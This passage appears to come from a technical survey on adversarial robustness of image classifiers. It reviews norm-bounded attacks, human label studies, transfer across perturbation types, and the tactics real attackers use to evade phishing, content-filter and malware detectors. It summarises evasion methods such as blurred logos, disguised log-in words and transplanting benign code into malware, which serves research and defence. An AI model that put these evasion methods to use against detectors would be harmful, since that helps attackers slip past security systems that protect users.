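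These changes could be of any size. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, thought this made the attack trivial, because any ordinary 3 that a model mistakes for an 8 would count as an altered 8. They therefore required the change to stay within $\epsilon$. They used the term "sensitivity-based" for the usual norm-bounded adversarial examples, in which the model's answer changes but the correct one should not. In one of their invariance-based examples, changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5, but an overly invariant model still answers "3".

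The standard test counts a model as robust if it answers "3" to this image and as fooled if it answers "5". *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) points out that a model with the same answer for every image has no sensitivity-based adversarial examples. Clean accuracy would show the problem with that model, but the paper's next example is harder to dismiss. A digit classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white resists most L-infinity changes, but rounding can make an image that people read as a 1 identical to another that they read as a 4.

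### Why no budget is right

Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the labelling oracle if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. For an image $x$ with label $y$, the smallest change that produces a different class is

$$\epsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|\Delta\| : c(x+\Delta) \neq y\},$$

leaving out changes that produce an image of nothing recognisable. Suppose that the distance is misaligned around $x$. Then some image $x_2$ of another class lies at distance $\epsilon^*(x)$, and some image $x_1$ of the same class as $x$ lies farther away.

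- If $\epsilon$ is smaller than $\epsilon^*(x)$, the ball does not reach $x_1$. The model can pass the test and still get $x_1$ wrong, so it may be too sensitive.
- If $\epsilon$ is larger than $\epsilon^*(x)$, the ball contains $x_2$. A model that gives one answer throughout the ball gets $x_2$ wrong, so it is too invariant.

The model is certain to make the error when the budget is large, but when the budget is small, something else in its training might make it right about $x_1$. The argument therefore shows that robustness in a norm ball is not enough to make a model robust, but it leaves open whether a small ball is a useful test.

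Tramèr and colleagues illustrate the problem with an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch. Replacing the bird with a pineapple changes the image by an L2 distance of 19, and random noise with the same L2 norm is imperceptible. A classifier whose output stays the same under every change of that size must label the pineapple a goldfinch. The researchers expect the same difficulty in any dataset with small objects, because covering a small object takes only a small L2 change.

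They prove that building a perfectly aligned distance to replace the norm is as hard as building a perfect classifier. With an aligned distance for digits, we could store one labelled image of each of the ten digits and give any new image the label of the nearest stored one. Alignment guarantees that the nearest stored image has the correct label, so this classifier would never make a mistake. Conversely, a perfect classifier gives an aligned distance, which is 0 between images with the same label and 1 between all others. A distance such as LPIPS can still be better than a norm, but a perfect one would require solving the original classification task.

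### Label changes on MNIST

Tramèr and colleagues altered 100 MNIST test digits to find out how often the correct label changes inside the norm balls that researchers use. For each digit, they rotated, shifted, slanted and resized training digits of other classes to find a close match, then altered the test digit towards it. For L-infinity, they moved every pixel as far towards the match as the budget allowed. For L0, they grouped the differing pixels into clusters and tried to keep only the clusters that mattered, changing an average of 25.9 pixels in the successful examples.

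One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the norm bound. Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who judged the image agreed on a label other than the original.

| Attack | Share of images whose label changed |
|---|---|
| None (unaltered digits) | 0% |
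| L0, generated | 55% |
| L-infinity 0.3, generated | 21% |
| L-infinity 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L-infinity 0.4, generated | 37% |
| L-infinity 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The jump from 26% to 88% is easier to understand given that nearly all MNIST pixels are close to black (0) or white (1). With a budget of 0.3, an attacker can fade an old stroke from 1 to 0.7 and draw a new one at 0.3, which leaves the old stroke much brighter. With a budget of 0.4, the two strokes are at 0.6 and 0.4, and a person can easily mistake the faded one for background.

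Tramèr and colleagues then tested several networks on the images whose label had changed. For the generated images at 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people 33% of the time, while Mądry and colleagues' network, trained at that budget, never did so. The exact percentages mean little because they come from only about 20 images, but the robust models also did worse than the undefended one on the other generated sets. When the researchers trained a series of networks with budgets from 0 to 0.4, those trained with larger budgets agreed with people less often. Even training budgets below 0.1 made a network more vulnerable to these images than an undefended one.

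### The certified network

In 2019 Zhang and colleagues released an MNIST network with a certified accuracy of 87% at an L-infinity budget of 0.4. The certificate proves that, for 87% of test digits $x$ with label $y$,

$$C(x') = y \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\|_\infty \le 0.4.$$

On Tramèr and colleagues' 100 generated images at this budget, the network returned the original label 96% of the time, but its label matched the one people gave on only 63% of the images. On the 50 images made by hand, its label matched people's on 12%.

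Tramèr and colleagues found nothing wrong with the proof. The mistake was to conclude that the network had 87% robust accuracy, which requires $C(x') = c(x')$ throughout the ball. People had changed their answers on 37% and 88% of the images, so a program that just repeated each digit's original label would also have scored about 63% and 12%. The network's output stayed the same, as certified, even on images where the correct label had changed.

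Training such a network need not ruin its ordinary accuracy, because MNIST digits are centred and tidy, so the ambiguous images inside the balls never appear in the training or test set. The network can therefore rely on what Tramèr and colleagues call overly robust features, which predict the label in the dataset and survive large perturbations but do not define the class. One example is the number of bright pixels. In general, this count should be a poor guide to whether a digit is an 8, but in MNIST it is a fairly good predictor and remains one under L-infinity changes of 0.4.

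They reproduce the effect in an artificial dataset. The correct label is the sign of the first feature, which is always $+\tfrac12$ or $-\tfrac12$. The second feature is $+1$ or $-1$ and almost always matches the label in the cleaned-up data researchers collect. A classifier that uses only the second feature is accurate on these data and withstands any L-infinity change up to 0.99. But an attacker who may change values by more than 0.5 can reverse the first feature, and with it the correct label, without changing the classifier's answer. The second feature is thus the reverse of Ilyas and colleagues' non-robust features, which predict the label but are too easy to disturb.

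Networks trained on rotated and shifted digits agreed with people more often, because the training made them rely less on some of the accidental regularities in MNIST. But those trained with large perturbation budgets still did worse than an undefended network.

### Are the MNIST budgets too large?

An L-infinity budget of 0.3 is nearly ten times the usual 8/255 on CIFAR-10, so a defender of the norm ball can reply that the MNIST result shows only that 0.3 was a bad choice. Tramèr and colleagues used MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which anyone had achieved strong robustness at large budgets. They expected the same problem to appear on other datasets once models became robust enough.

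*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) offers the best evidence for the reply. It measures the L-infinity distance between the closest images with different labels in four datasets. Apart from a handful of duplicates and very noisy images, that distance exceeded $2\epsilon$ at the usual budgets, so no two balls of radius $\epsilon$ around differently labelled images overlapped. In SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the closest pair was 0.094 apart, compared with $2\epsilon \approx 0.063$. A classifier can therefore be both accurate and robust on all but those few images.

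This does not establish that every point in the balls keeps its label. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) treats the measurements as a minimum distance between real-world objects of different classes, but they cover only the pictures that were collected. MNIST is a counterexample to the wider reading. The closest digits of different classes in Goodfellow's comparison were 0.76 apart, well over twice 0.3, so MNIST passes the same test at that budget. People still changed their labels for 21% of the generated images. Finding out whether a perturbation changes the correct label therefore requires asking people, at the budgets in use.

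### CIFAR-10 at 8/255

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, did this for the standard CIFAR-10 test. They wanted to know why the best robust accuracy had stalled at about 71%. They first trained networks of many sizes on up to 100 million artificial images and fitted curves to the results. For training images as good as real ones, the curve has the form

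$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training images, and the other symbols are fitted constants. More parameters and more images shrink the first two terms, but $E$ remains. They converted the remaining loss into accuracy and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. Reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024.

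They also used the curves to choose a better balance of network size and data, and their best network reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack. It misclassified 2,629 attacked images. Three members of the team and GPT-4, an OpenAI model, labelled these images and rated their confidence as high or low. The three people averaged about 64% correct. They did much better on the unaltered versions, so the difficulty of the original photographs explains only part of their errors.

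Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one rater gave it with high confidence. Under this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. They called 39% of the invalid images deceptive, meaning that most raters gave the network's label instead of the original one. The rest were ambiguous and showed no clear object.

| | All images | Valid images only |
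|---|---|---|
| Best network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Average person (estimate) | 90.46% | 96.46% |

The human estimates are probably too high, because they assume that people would get all 7,371 other attacked images right, which nobody checked. There were also only three raters, and they came from the research team. The agreement between 90.46% and the predicted ceiling is suggestive, but the ceiling is an extrapolation far beyond any network yet trained.

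On the deceptive images, the CIFAR-10 network was marked wrong for changing its answer even though people changed theirs too. This is the reverse of the MNIST failure, in which the certified network was marked right for keeping an answer that had become wrong. But there were only about 280 deceptive images, less than 3% of the test set. Invalid images of both kinds made up a little over a quarter of the network's errors, and at least some raters could still see the right object in the rest. At 8/255, the premise that the correct answer stays the same is false for some images, and a score in the seventies is perhaps six points too low, but most of the gap between networks and people is real.

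We cannot infer from the 727 invalid images how many balls contain a label change. AutoAttack stops once it finds a point that fools the network, so it may miss nearby points that would change a person's answer.

*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) reports a similar effect on CIFAR-100. A programming error had caused a published attack on a defence Fort helped design to exceed the 8/255 limit by up to 20 times. When he ran attacks that respected the limit, some of the successful ones seemed to change what people saw. He showed two of these images to a lecture audience with a short list of classes, and most people took a house for a road and a sea for a mountain, as the model had. Two images chosen by someone who helped design the defence are weak evidence, but they fit Bartoldson and colleagues' result.

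People disagree about some labels even before any attack. According to *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024), people who relabelled CIFAR-10 gave uncertain labels to over a third of the images. Even an ideal classifier makes some errors on such data, and *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) proves that this unavoidable error is larger when the answer must also hold throughout a ball around the input. So a score of 100% may be the wrong target for certified methods as well.

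### Larger photographs

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested whether perturbing photographs of 224 by 224 pixels changed how people categorized them. They used networks to design the perturbations, showed people each perturbed image for a fifth of a second, and asked them to choose among nine categories such as dog, bird and crab. With an L2 budget of 30, perturbations from an ordinary network had little effect on people, but those from an adversarially trained network led them to abandon the original category about 90% of the time. When a perturbation targeted a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Viewing times between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds made little difference.

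A change of 30 is well below the typical distance of about 130 between two ImageNet photographs, but it is ten times the budget of 3 used to train the network. Spread evenly, it moves each pixel value by about 20 steps out of 255. People chose the intended category 10% of the time only once the perturbations reached a length of about 9. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the correct label can change within a large L2 ball around a photograph, but it gives little reason to doubt the labels within a budget of 3.

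The problem came to light late partly because attacks on ordinary networks mostly produce noise that people ignore, so the correct label almost always stays the same. As networks come to depend on features that people use, attackers have to alter those features, and some of the altered images really do show something else. For most classes, networks are still some way from that point. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* finds that even highly robust networks confidently accept a vastly larger range of images as belonging to a class than people would, except for a few classes where the range is unusually narrow.

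### Putting the correct label into the definition

Several papers have rewritten the definition so that a perturbation that changes the correct label no longer counts as an attack. In *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018), a perturbation is adversarial only if a reference classifier, such as human vision, gives the same label before and after, and *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) has the same requirement. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) separates the images in each ball that keep the correct label from those whose correct label is different, to train at larger budgets. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* goes further and requires the model to match the true label probabilities at every point, instead of applying the probabilities at the centre to the whole ball.

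These definitions are more accurate, but they bring back the human labelling that the norm ball was meant to avoid. For *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023), ten people labelled 500 generated digits so that a network could train on them. Bartoldson and colleagues' networks used more than twice as many attacked images, at least 1,024, for a single training update.

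Checking labels is more practical in a final test. Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing images from the CIFAR-10 benchmark if AutoAttack can make them invalid. But AutoAttack produces different images for each network, so a list based on one network may not work for another, and someone would have to check the new failures each time.

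## Does robustness to one kind of perturbation carry over to others?

Carlini and colleagues see work inside the norm ball as a useful exercise, but that view depends on progress there also helping outside it. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network suggests it may not, since its accuracy was 0% when an attacker changed only the background. But one network on one dataset can't show whether norm-bounded training usually helps against other attacks, makes no difference or does harm, and researchers have found examples of all three.

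### Larger and smaller budgets

The smallest change that goes beyond a norm ball is a slightly larger ball under the same norm. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) tested five small CIFAR-10 networks released by other researchers. The table gives the networks' robust accuracy at three L-infinity budgets.

| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
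|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| KW (minimises a proven bound on the loss) | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| MMR + AT (adversarial training plus a penalty for decision boundaries close to the data) | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| MMR-UNIV (a similar penalty meant to cover all Lp norms) | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training comes first at 1/255 and last among the four defences at 8/255, so a paper that reports a single budget can make either adversarial training or KW look better. Of 22 papers on robustness at three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 reported a single budget. Risse and colleagues recommend plotting the error rate against $\epsilon$ instead. When they did this for an MNIST network trained with a budget of 0.1, the curve changed slope at about 0.1. Training may have pushed the decision boundary just past the distance the standard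 test checks.

Every defended network still did better than the ordinary one at all three budgets. So robustness does carry over to larger budgets, but a claim that one method is more robust than another may hold only for the budgets tested.

### From one norm to another

An attacker may also be able to choose between several kinds of perturbation. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, define two ways to score a model $f$ in this situation. Let $S_1, \ldots, S_n$ be the sets of changes that each kind allows, and let $R(f; S)$ be the model's error rate against the worst change in $S$. Then

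$$R_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R(f; S_i), \qquad R_{\text{max}} = R\big(f;\, S_1 \cup \cdots \cup S_n\big).$$

Average accuracy treats the attacks as separate tests. Worst-case accuracy counts an image as correct only if the model withstands every kind of attack on it, which is closer to what security requires. If a model has 80% accuracy against each of two attacks, its average is 80%, but its worst-case accuracy could be anywhere from 60% to 80%, depending on how many of the errors occur on the same images.

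Tramèr and Boneh proved that robustness under different norms can conflict. They used an artificial dataset from Tsipras and colleagues, where an L-infinity attacker can make the many weak features indicate the wrong label but cannot reverse the one strong feature. An L1 attacker, whose budget limits the sum of all changes, can turn the strong feature from $+1$ to $-1$ with a budget of 2, but spreading that budget over 10,000 weak features moves their average by only 0.0002.

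No classifier can resist both attackers. The L1 attacker can reverse the strong feature in examples of class $+1$, and the L-infinity attacker can shift every weak feature in examples of class $-1$ by $2\eta$, from a mean of $-\eta$ to $+\eta$. The two groups then have the same distribution but different correct labels, so whatever share of the first group a classifier gets right, it gets the same share of the second group wrong. The same is true with the classes swapped. Accuracy under the two attacks therefore adds up to at most 100%, and the average can't exceed 50%, which a classifier that always gives the same answer also achieves.

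On MNIST, Tramèr and Boneh trained networks against single norms and then against three norms together, using whichever attack produced the highest loss on each image.

| Training | L-infinity 0.3 | L1 10 | L2 2 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 12.4% | 8.5% | 7.0% | 0.0% |
| L-infinity | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 38.2% | 6.8% |
| L1 | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 43.0% | 0.0% |
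| L2 | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 46.7% | 0.4% |
| All three | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 63.4% | 52.4% |

Training against L1 or L2 attacks also helps against the other, but neither helps against L-infinity attacks. The L-infinity network does no better than an ordinary one against L1 and only slightly better against L2. If the norms did not conflict, one network could have matched the best single-norm result in each column, with worst-case accuracy as high as 71.8%.

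The figure of 52.4% would have looked much better if Tramèr and Boneh had relied on attacks that follow the gradient, because the network appeared robust to L1 and L2 changes under such attacks. They exposed the weakness with attacks that look only at the network's answers. The cause was a trick that the L-infinity network had also learned. Its first layer computes, for an input value $x$,

$$z = \max\big(0,\ \alpha(x - \epsilon)\big), \qquad \alpha > 0,$$

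so it ignores any pixel darker than $\epsilon$. Most MNIST pixels are black, and an L-infinity attacker can't raise them above $\epsilon$. An L1 or L2 attacker can concentrate her budget on a few pixels and push them past the threshold. But below the threshold $z$ is constant, so the gradient is zero and gives an attack no reason to start pushing. Adversarial training had taught the network to hide its errors from the attack used in training, which researchers had thought a strong attack such as projected gradient descent would prevent.

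The conflict is much milder on photographs. A CIFAR-10 network trained against L-infinity changes of 4/255 had 71.0% accuracy against them and 16.4% against L1 changes of 2000/255. An ordinary network scored 0% on both. Robustness transferred better from L1 training, which gave 66.2% accuracy against L1 changes and 53.4% against L-infinity changes. The best network trained on both reached 61.1% in the worst case, about five points below what would be possible without a conflict.

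Risse and colleagues found that, with the MMR + AT method on CIFAR-10, a network trained against L-infinity perturbations was more robust under both L-infinity and L2 than one trained against L2. It was also more robust under both norms than a network trained with MMR-UNIV, a method designed to cover all Lp norms. This is evidence against a general rule that training under one norm sacrifices robustness under the others, but it comes from one method and small networks.

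Some transfer between norms follows from geometry. Suppose that the strongest permitted L1 change lowers a linear classifier's score for the correct class by $A$, and the strongest L-infinity change lowers it by $B$. An attacker who uses a share $\beta$ of the L1 budget and $1-\beta$ of the L-infinity budget lowers it by at most

$$\beta A + (1-\beta)B \ \le\ \max(A, B),$$

so a classifier that survives both pure attacks also survives every mixture. Mixtures of L1 and L-infinity changes can cover a whole L2 ball, and Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, prove that training a linear classifier on the other two norms is enough for L2 robustness at the budget they chose. Neural networks behaved similarly. In training runs that offered all three attacks, the L2 attack was almost never the strongest, and networks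 trained without it were about as robust to L2 changes as networks trained for them.

Improving robustness under one norm often improves it under others, at least on photographs. The MNIST threshold is a clear exception because it raises the L-infinity score without helping under any other norm. This helps explain why Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network failed when attackers switched to L1.

### Rotations and translations

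Small rotations and shifts, like those in Sharif and colleagues' images of a dog and a horse, can take a picture far outside the norm ball. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran, Mądry and colleagues (2017) let an attacker rotate an image by up to 30° and shift it by up to about 10% of its width and height (three pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10). The attacker chooses only three numbers, the angle and the two shifts, so the researchers could search almost exhaustively. Their grid combined 31 angles with five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, giving $31 \times 5 \times 5 = 775$ versions of each image. They counted an image as correct only if the network classified every version correctly. They compared this grid search with a single random transformation, the worst of ten random ones, and a search that followed the gradient for 200 steps.

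| Network | Unaltered images | One random change | Worst of ten | Gradient search | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.3% | 94.2% | 73.3% | 79.8% | 26.0% |
| MNIST, L-infinity training | 98.7% | 88.0% | 51.2% | 81.2% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.6% | 60.9% | 20.1% | 62.7% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity training | 80.2% | 58.3% | 19.4% | 33.2% | 6.0% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 76.0% | 63.4% | 47.8% | 63.1% | 31.4% |

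L-infinity training made almost no difference to robustness against rotations and shifts on CIFAR-10, but it seriously reduced that robustness on MNIST, where the harm came from shifts. When the attacker could only shift the digit, accuracy was 89.8% for the ordinary MNIST network and 34.1% for the L-infinity one. When the attacker could only rotate it, both scored about 71% to 72%. Engstrom and colleagues describe robustness to L-infinity perturbations and robustness to these spatial changes as largely orthogonal, meaning that one is a poor predictor of the other. Their description fits the CIFAR-10 results better than the MNIST results, where L-infinity training made the network much more vulnerable to shifts.

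The attack still worked when no part of the object was cut off. On CIFAR-10 images with a black border wide enough to keep every pixel in view, the ordinary network scored only 6.6%.

Gradient search, which works inside a norm ball, also fails here. It did worse than ten random guesses in every row of the table, because the loss has many small peaks as the angle and shifts change, and the search gets stuck on one of them. An evaluator who relied on it would measure the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy as 62.7% instead of 2.8%. An attacker doesn't need gradients, since ten random guesses are enough to fool the network on most CIFAR-10 images.

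Training on rotations and shifts can make networks more robust to them. Engstrom and colleagues trained on the worst of ten random transformations, and at test time took a majority vote of the network's predictions on several randomly transformed copies of the image. Worst-case accuracy rose to 98% on MNIST, 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet. But this training does not make networks robust to norm-bounded perturbations. In Tramèr and Boneh's experiments, a CIFAR-10 network trained on rotations and shifts had 82.5% accuracy against them and 0.0% against L-infinity changes of 4/255.

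Tramèr and Boneh proved that this conflict, too, is nearly unavoidable on a version of the artificial dataset. They arranged its features in a grid, like pixels, so that a rotation or shift can move the strong feature to any of $N$ positions. A classifier can either ignore those positions and rely on the weak features elsewhere, which leaves it open to L-infinity attacks, or rely on the strong feature, which the spatial attacker can hide. The average error is at least one half minus a term proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$.

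On real images, a network can be trained to be partly robust to both L-infinity and spatial changes. A CIFAR-10 network trained on the stronger of the two attacks for each image kept 69.6% accuracy against L-infinity changes, 75.2% against spatial ones, and 65.7% in the worst case, where the attacker uses whichever of the two works on each image. Combining a partial rotation and shift with a correspondingly smaller L-infinity change reduced worst-case accuracy to 56.0%. On MNIST, the same combination reduced it from 83.8% to 62.6%. The guarantee for mixtures of norms does not extend to rotations, even for linear classifiers, so a model trained against each attack separately may still be vulnerable to a combination of them.

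Better scores within the norm ball have not made models more robust to geometric changes. Rotations and shifts are also common when there is no attacker, so this failure matters even to researchers who don't care about security.

### Fog, snow and other unforeseen attacks

A defender could train in advance against rotations and norm-bounded changes, but a real attacker may use something the defender never considered. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes against one of five kinds of attack and tested them against all five, at a range of strengths. The attacks were L-infinity, L2, L1, changes to the values stored in a JPEG, and elastic deformation, a smooth warping of the picture. Training against strong elastic deformation raised accuracy against it but lowered accuracy against the other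 four attacks. Compared with L-infinity training, L2 training gave slightly lower accuracy against L-infinity attacks and higher accuracy against all the others.

The same team then built a benchmark called ImageNet-UA, in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019). It has six attacks, which defenders may not use in training: L1, JPEG, elastic deformation, fog, snow and Gabor noise (a pattern of stripes). Most still use a norm, but not on the pixels. The snow attack, for example, adjusts the brightness and direction of artificial snowflakes. To compare attacks of different strength, the researchers divided a network's accuracy by the best accuracy that training against the attack itself could achieve, written ATA:

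$$\text{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{Acc}(A, \epsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{ATA}(A, \epsilon_k)}.$$

A score of 100 means the network does as well as it would have if its developers had known about the attack. The table's last column averages the score over the six unforeseen attacks.

| L-infinity training budget | Clean accuracy | Score against L-infinity | Score against unforeseen attacks |
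|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1/255 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Up to a budget of 4/255, the scores against L-infinity attacks and unforeseen attacks both rise, which supports the hope that progress against norm-bounded attacks carries over to others. Between 8/255 and 16/255, the L-infinity score keeps rising while the unforeseen-attack score falls, so a researcher who measured only the former would think the network was still improving. The best L2 network scored 50.7 against the unforeseen attacks. Training on L2 and L-infinity together added only 0.2 points and required twice the computation.

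In a 2023 revision of the paper, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues dropped the L1 and fog attacks, added four others and moved to all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The new "wood" attack overlays rings like those in timber, "glitch" shifts the colours within horizontal bars, "kaleidoscope" adds coloured polygons, and "pixel" makes parts of the image blocky. They ran a study with human participants to check that the attacks left the content of the images intact. The table gives accuracy for three networks with the ResNet-50 architecture.

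| Test | Ordinary training | L-infinity 8/255 training | L2 5 training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 76.1% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| JPEG | 0.0% | 6.9% | 39.7% |
| Elastic | 4.4% | 11.8% | 11.9% |
| Wood | 6.3% | 23.9% | 19.4% |
| Glitch | 0.4% | 14.4% | 12.2% |
| Kaleidoscope | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Pixel | 0.3% | 5.2% | 9.7% |
| Snow | 0.1% | 15.6% | 15.4% |
| Gabor | 0.9% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| Average of the eight attacks | 1.6% | 10.0% | 13.9% |

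Norm-bounded training helped against every attack, but barely against kaleidoscope and Gabor noise. Kaufmann and colleagues recommend L2 training over L-infinity because its average is higher, but in this table the whole difference comes from the JPEG attack. Without it, the averages are 10.4% for L-infinity and 10.2% for L2.

Other improvements in computer vision have helped about as much. ConvNeXt-V2-large, a 2023 network without adversarial training, scored 0.0% against L-infinity changes of 4/255 but averaged 19.2% against the eight attacks. ConvNeXt-base, an adversarially trained network from the previous generation, scored 58.0% on the L-infinity test and averaged 22.3% against the eight attacks. The comparison is not clean because the two networks differ in size and training data, but the L-infinity test makes the gap between them look far larger than the eight attacks do. DINOv2,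 a large model that learned its features from unlabelled images, had the highest average, 27.7%.

Combining L-infinity training with PixMix, which mixes training images with other pictures, worked better than either alone. On the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark, L-infinity training at 4/255 scored 37.3%, PixMix scored 15.0%, and the two together scored 45.1%. A method that trains against several norms at once scored 51.1%. Kaufmann and colleagues compare this with 21.4% for the best single-norm network, but elsewhere they report 45.8% for a single-norm network of the same architecture, so the true gain may be much smaller.

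Tests with random corruptions, which Ford and colleagues recommended as an easy check on defences, can't replace a benchmark that uses adversarial attacks. Kaufmann and colleagues found that accuracy on ImageNet-C tracked accuracy against their attacks only when the attacks didn't search for the worst-case perturbation. With the search included, the results looked more like those for norm-bounded attacks.

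Progress on norm-bounded robustness therefore brings only small and uneven gains against visible changes that leave the content intact. *Position: Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) observes that there is little theory to predict, from a defence's success against one attack, which others it will withstand. Without such theory, developers have to test a defence against a new kind of change before they can claim it is robust to it.

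## What do attackers on deployed systems do?

A defence that stops one kind of change may not stop another, so developers need to know which changes attackers make. For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues looked for evidence in systems that outside researchers rarely see. Their team included staff from Meta and Norton, and a leading security company let them inspect the logs of its phishing detector.

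### Phishing pages, illicit advertisements and spam

A phishing page imitates a company's website to collect passwords. The security company's detector uses several image classifiers to judge pages by their appearance, and sends any page it is unsure about to human analysts. For the 40 most commonly imitated websites, it was unsure about 9,174 pages in July 2022. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these before finding 100 that might be adversarial examples. They then worked out what had confused the detector, and often found more than one tactic on a page.

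| Tactic | Pages out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Company name in an altered style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| A different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several overlapping forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised log-in words, such as "Passwrd" | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

People can see all of these changes, and attackers can make them without knowing the detector's internals. Phishers have used some of them for decades to stop software from reading text in images.

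However, the sample probably leaves out the most successful evasions, because analysts never saw the pages that the detector confidently passed as harmless. An attacker who could compute gradients would aim for that result. Apruzzese and colleagues also admit that only the attacker could confirm how a given page was made.

In *Stealthy Porn*, Yuan and colleagues (2019) found similar behaviour in a much larger collection. They searched about four million social media images and identified more than 4,000 pornographic advertisements altered to get past filters. The noise and distortion were obvious, but the pictures still appealed to their intended audience. These advertisers resemble the attackers Gilmer and colleagues imagined, since they need to preserve the content and have no reason to hide the editing.

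On Facebook, a spammer has to get past more than an image classifier. Apruzzese and colleagues describe four layers of defence:

1. The first looks for bots and scripts, which also blocks attacks that rely on many rapid queries.
2. The second checks whether the account is fake or stolen.
3. The third looks for unusual behaviour, such as posting too fast.
4. The fourth examines the content, using the kind of classifier that most research papers attack.

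A spammer whose post disappears usually can't tell which layer caught it, and the same post may get a different response the next time. Because each post earns very little, she must send many, which exposes her to the first three layers. Someone who uploads a single altered picture from a genuine account may face only the fourth. The classifier's robustness therefore matters most against people who post little, such as the harasser in Gilmer and colleagues' example.

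### Malware has to keep working

In a 2020 contest that Apruzzese and colleagues also describe, attackers received 50 malicious Windows programs and could change them in any way that kept them working. The winning defence, which included a layer meant to catch attackers who probed it with repeated queries, stopped 77% of the programs submitted. The winning attackers still got all 50 programs past every detector by hiding each one inside another program.

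Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020) explain why norms fit malware badly in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*. A detector converts a program $z$ into a list of features $x = \varphi(z)$, such as the permissions it requests and the system functions it calls. An attack on the features finds a change $\delta$ that would make the detector answer "harmless". But the attacker has to deliver a program, and there is generally no way to run $\varphi$ backwards to get one. If she adds code to produce the features she wants, that code brings others with it. Her new program $z'$ therefore has the features

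$$\varphi(z') = x + \delta + \eta,$$

where $\eta$ stands for the side effects. She can use only the transformations available to her. The program must still do its damage, look plausible to anyone who inspects it, and survive preprocessing, such as the removal of code that never runs.

Suppose the detector uses yes-or-no features and the attacker wants to add five of them. The code she copies from a harmless app adds 40 more, so the L0 distance is 45, but the malware still works. Removing the permission that lets it send text messages changes only one feature but may make the malware useless. A norm ball can therefore exclude programs that the attacker could use and include feature lists that no working malware has. This undermines the necessity argument for the norm ball, which assumes that the attacker can reach every point in it.

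Malware can evade detectors despite the constraints. Pierazzi and colleagues transplanted code from harmless Android apps into malicious ones and evaded both a leading detector and a hardened version of it. They automatically produced thousands of working apps, taking a few minutes on average for each. In *Adversarial attacks that matter*, a talk that urged researchers to attack real systems, Carlini said of malware that "Lp perturbations don't matter".

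### How much access attackers have

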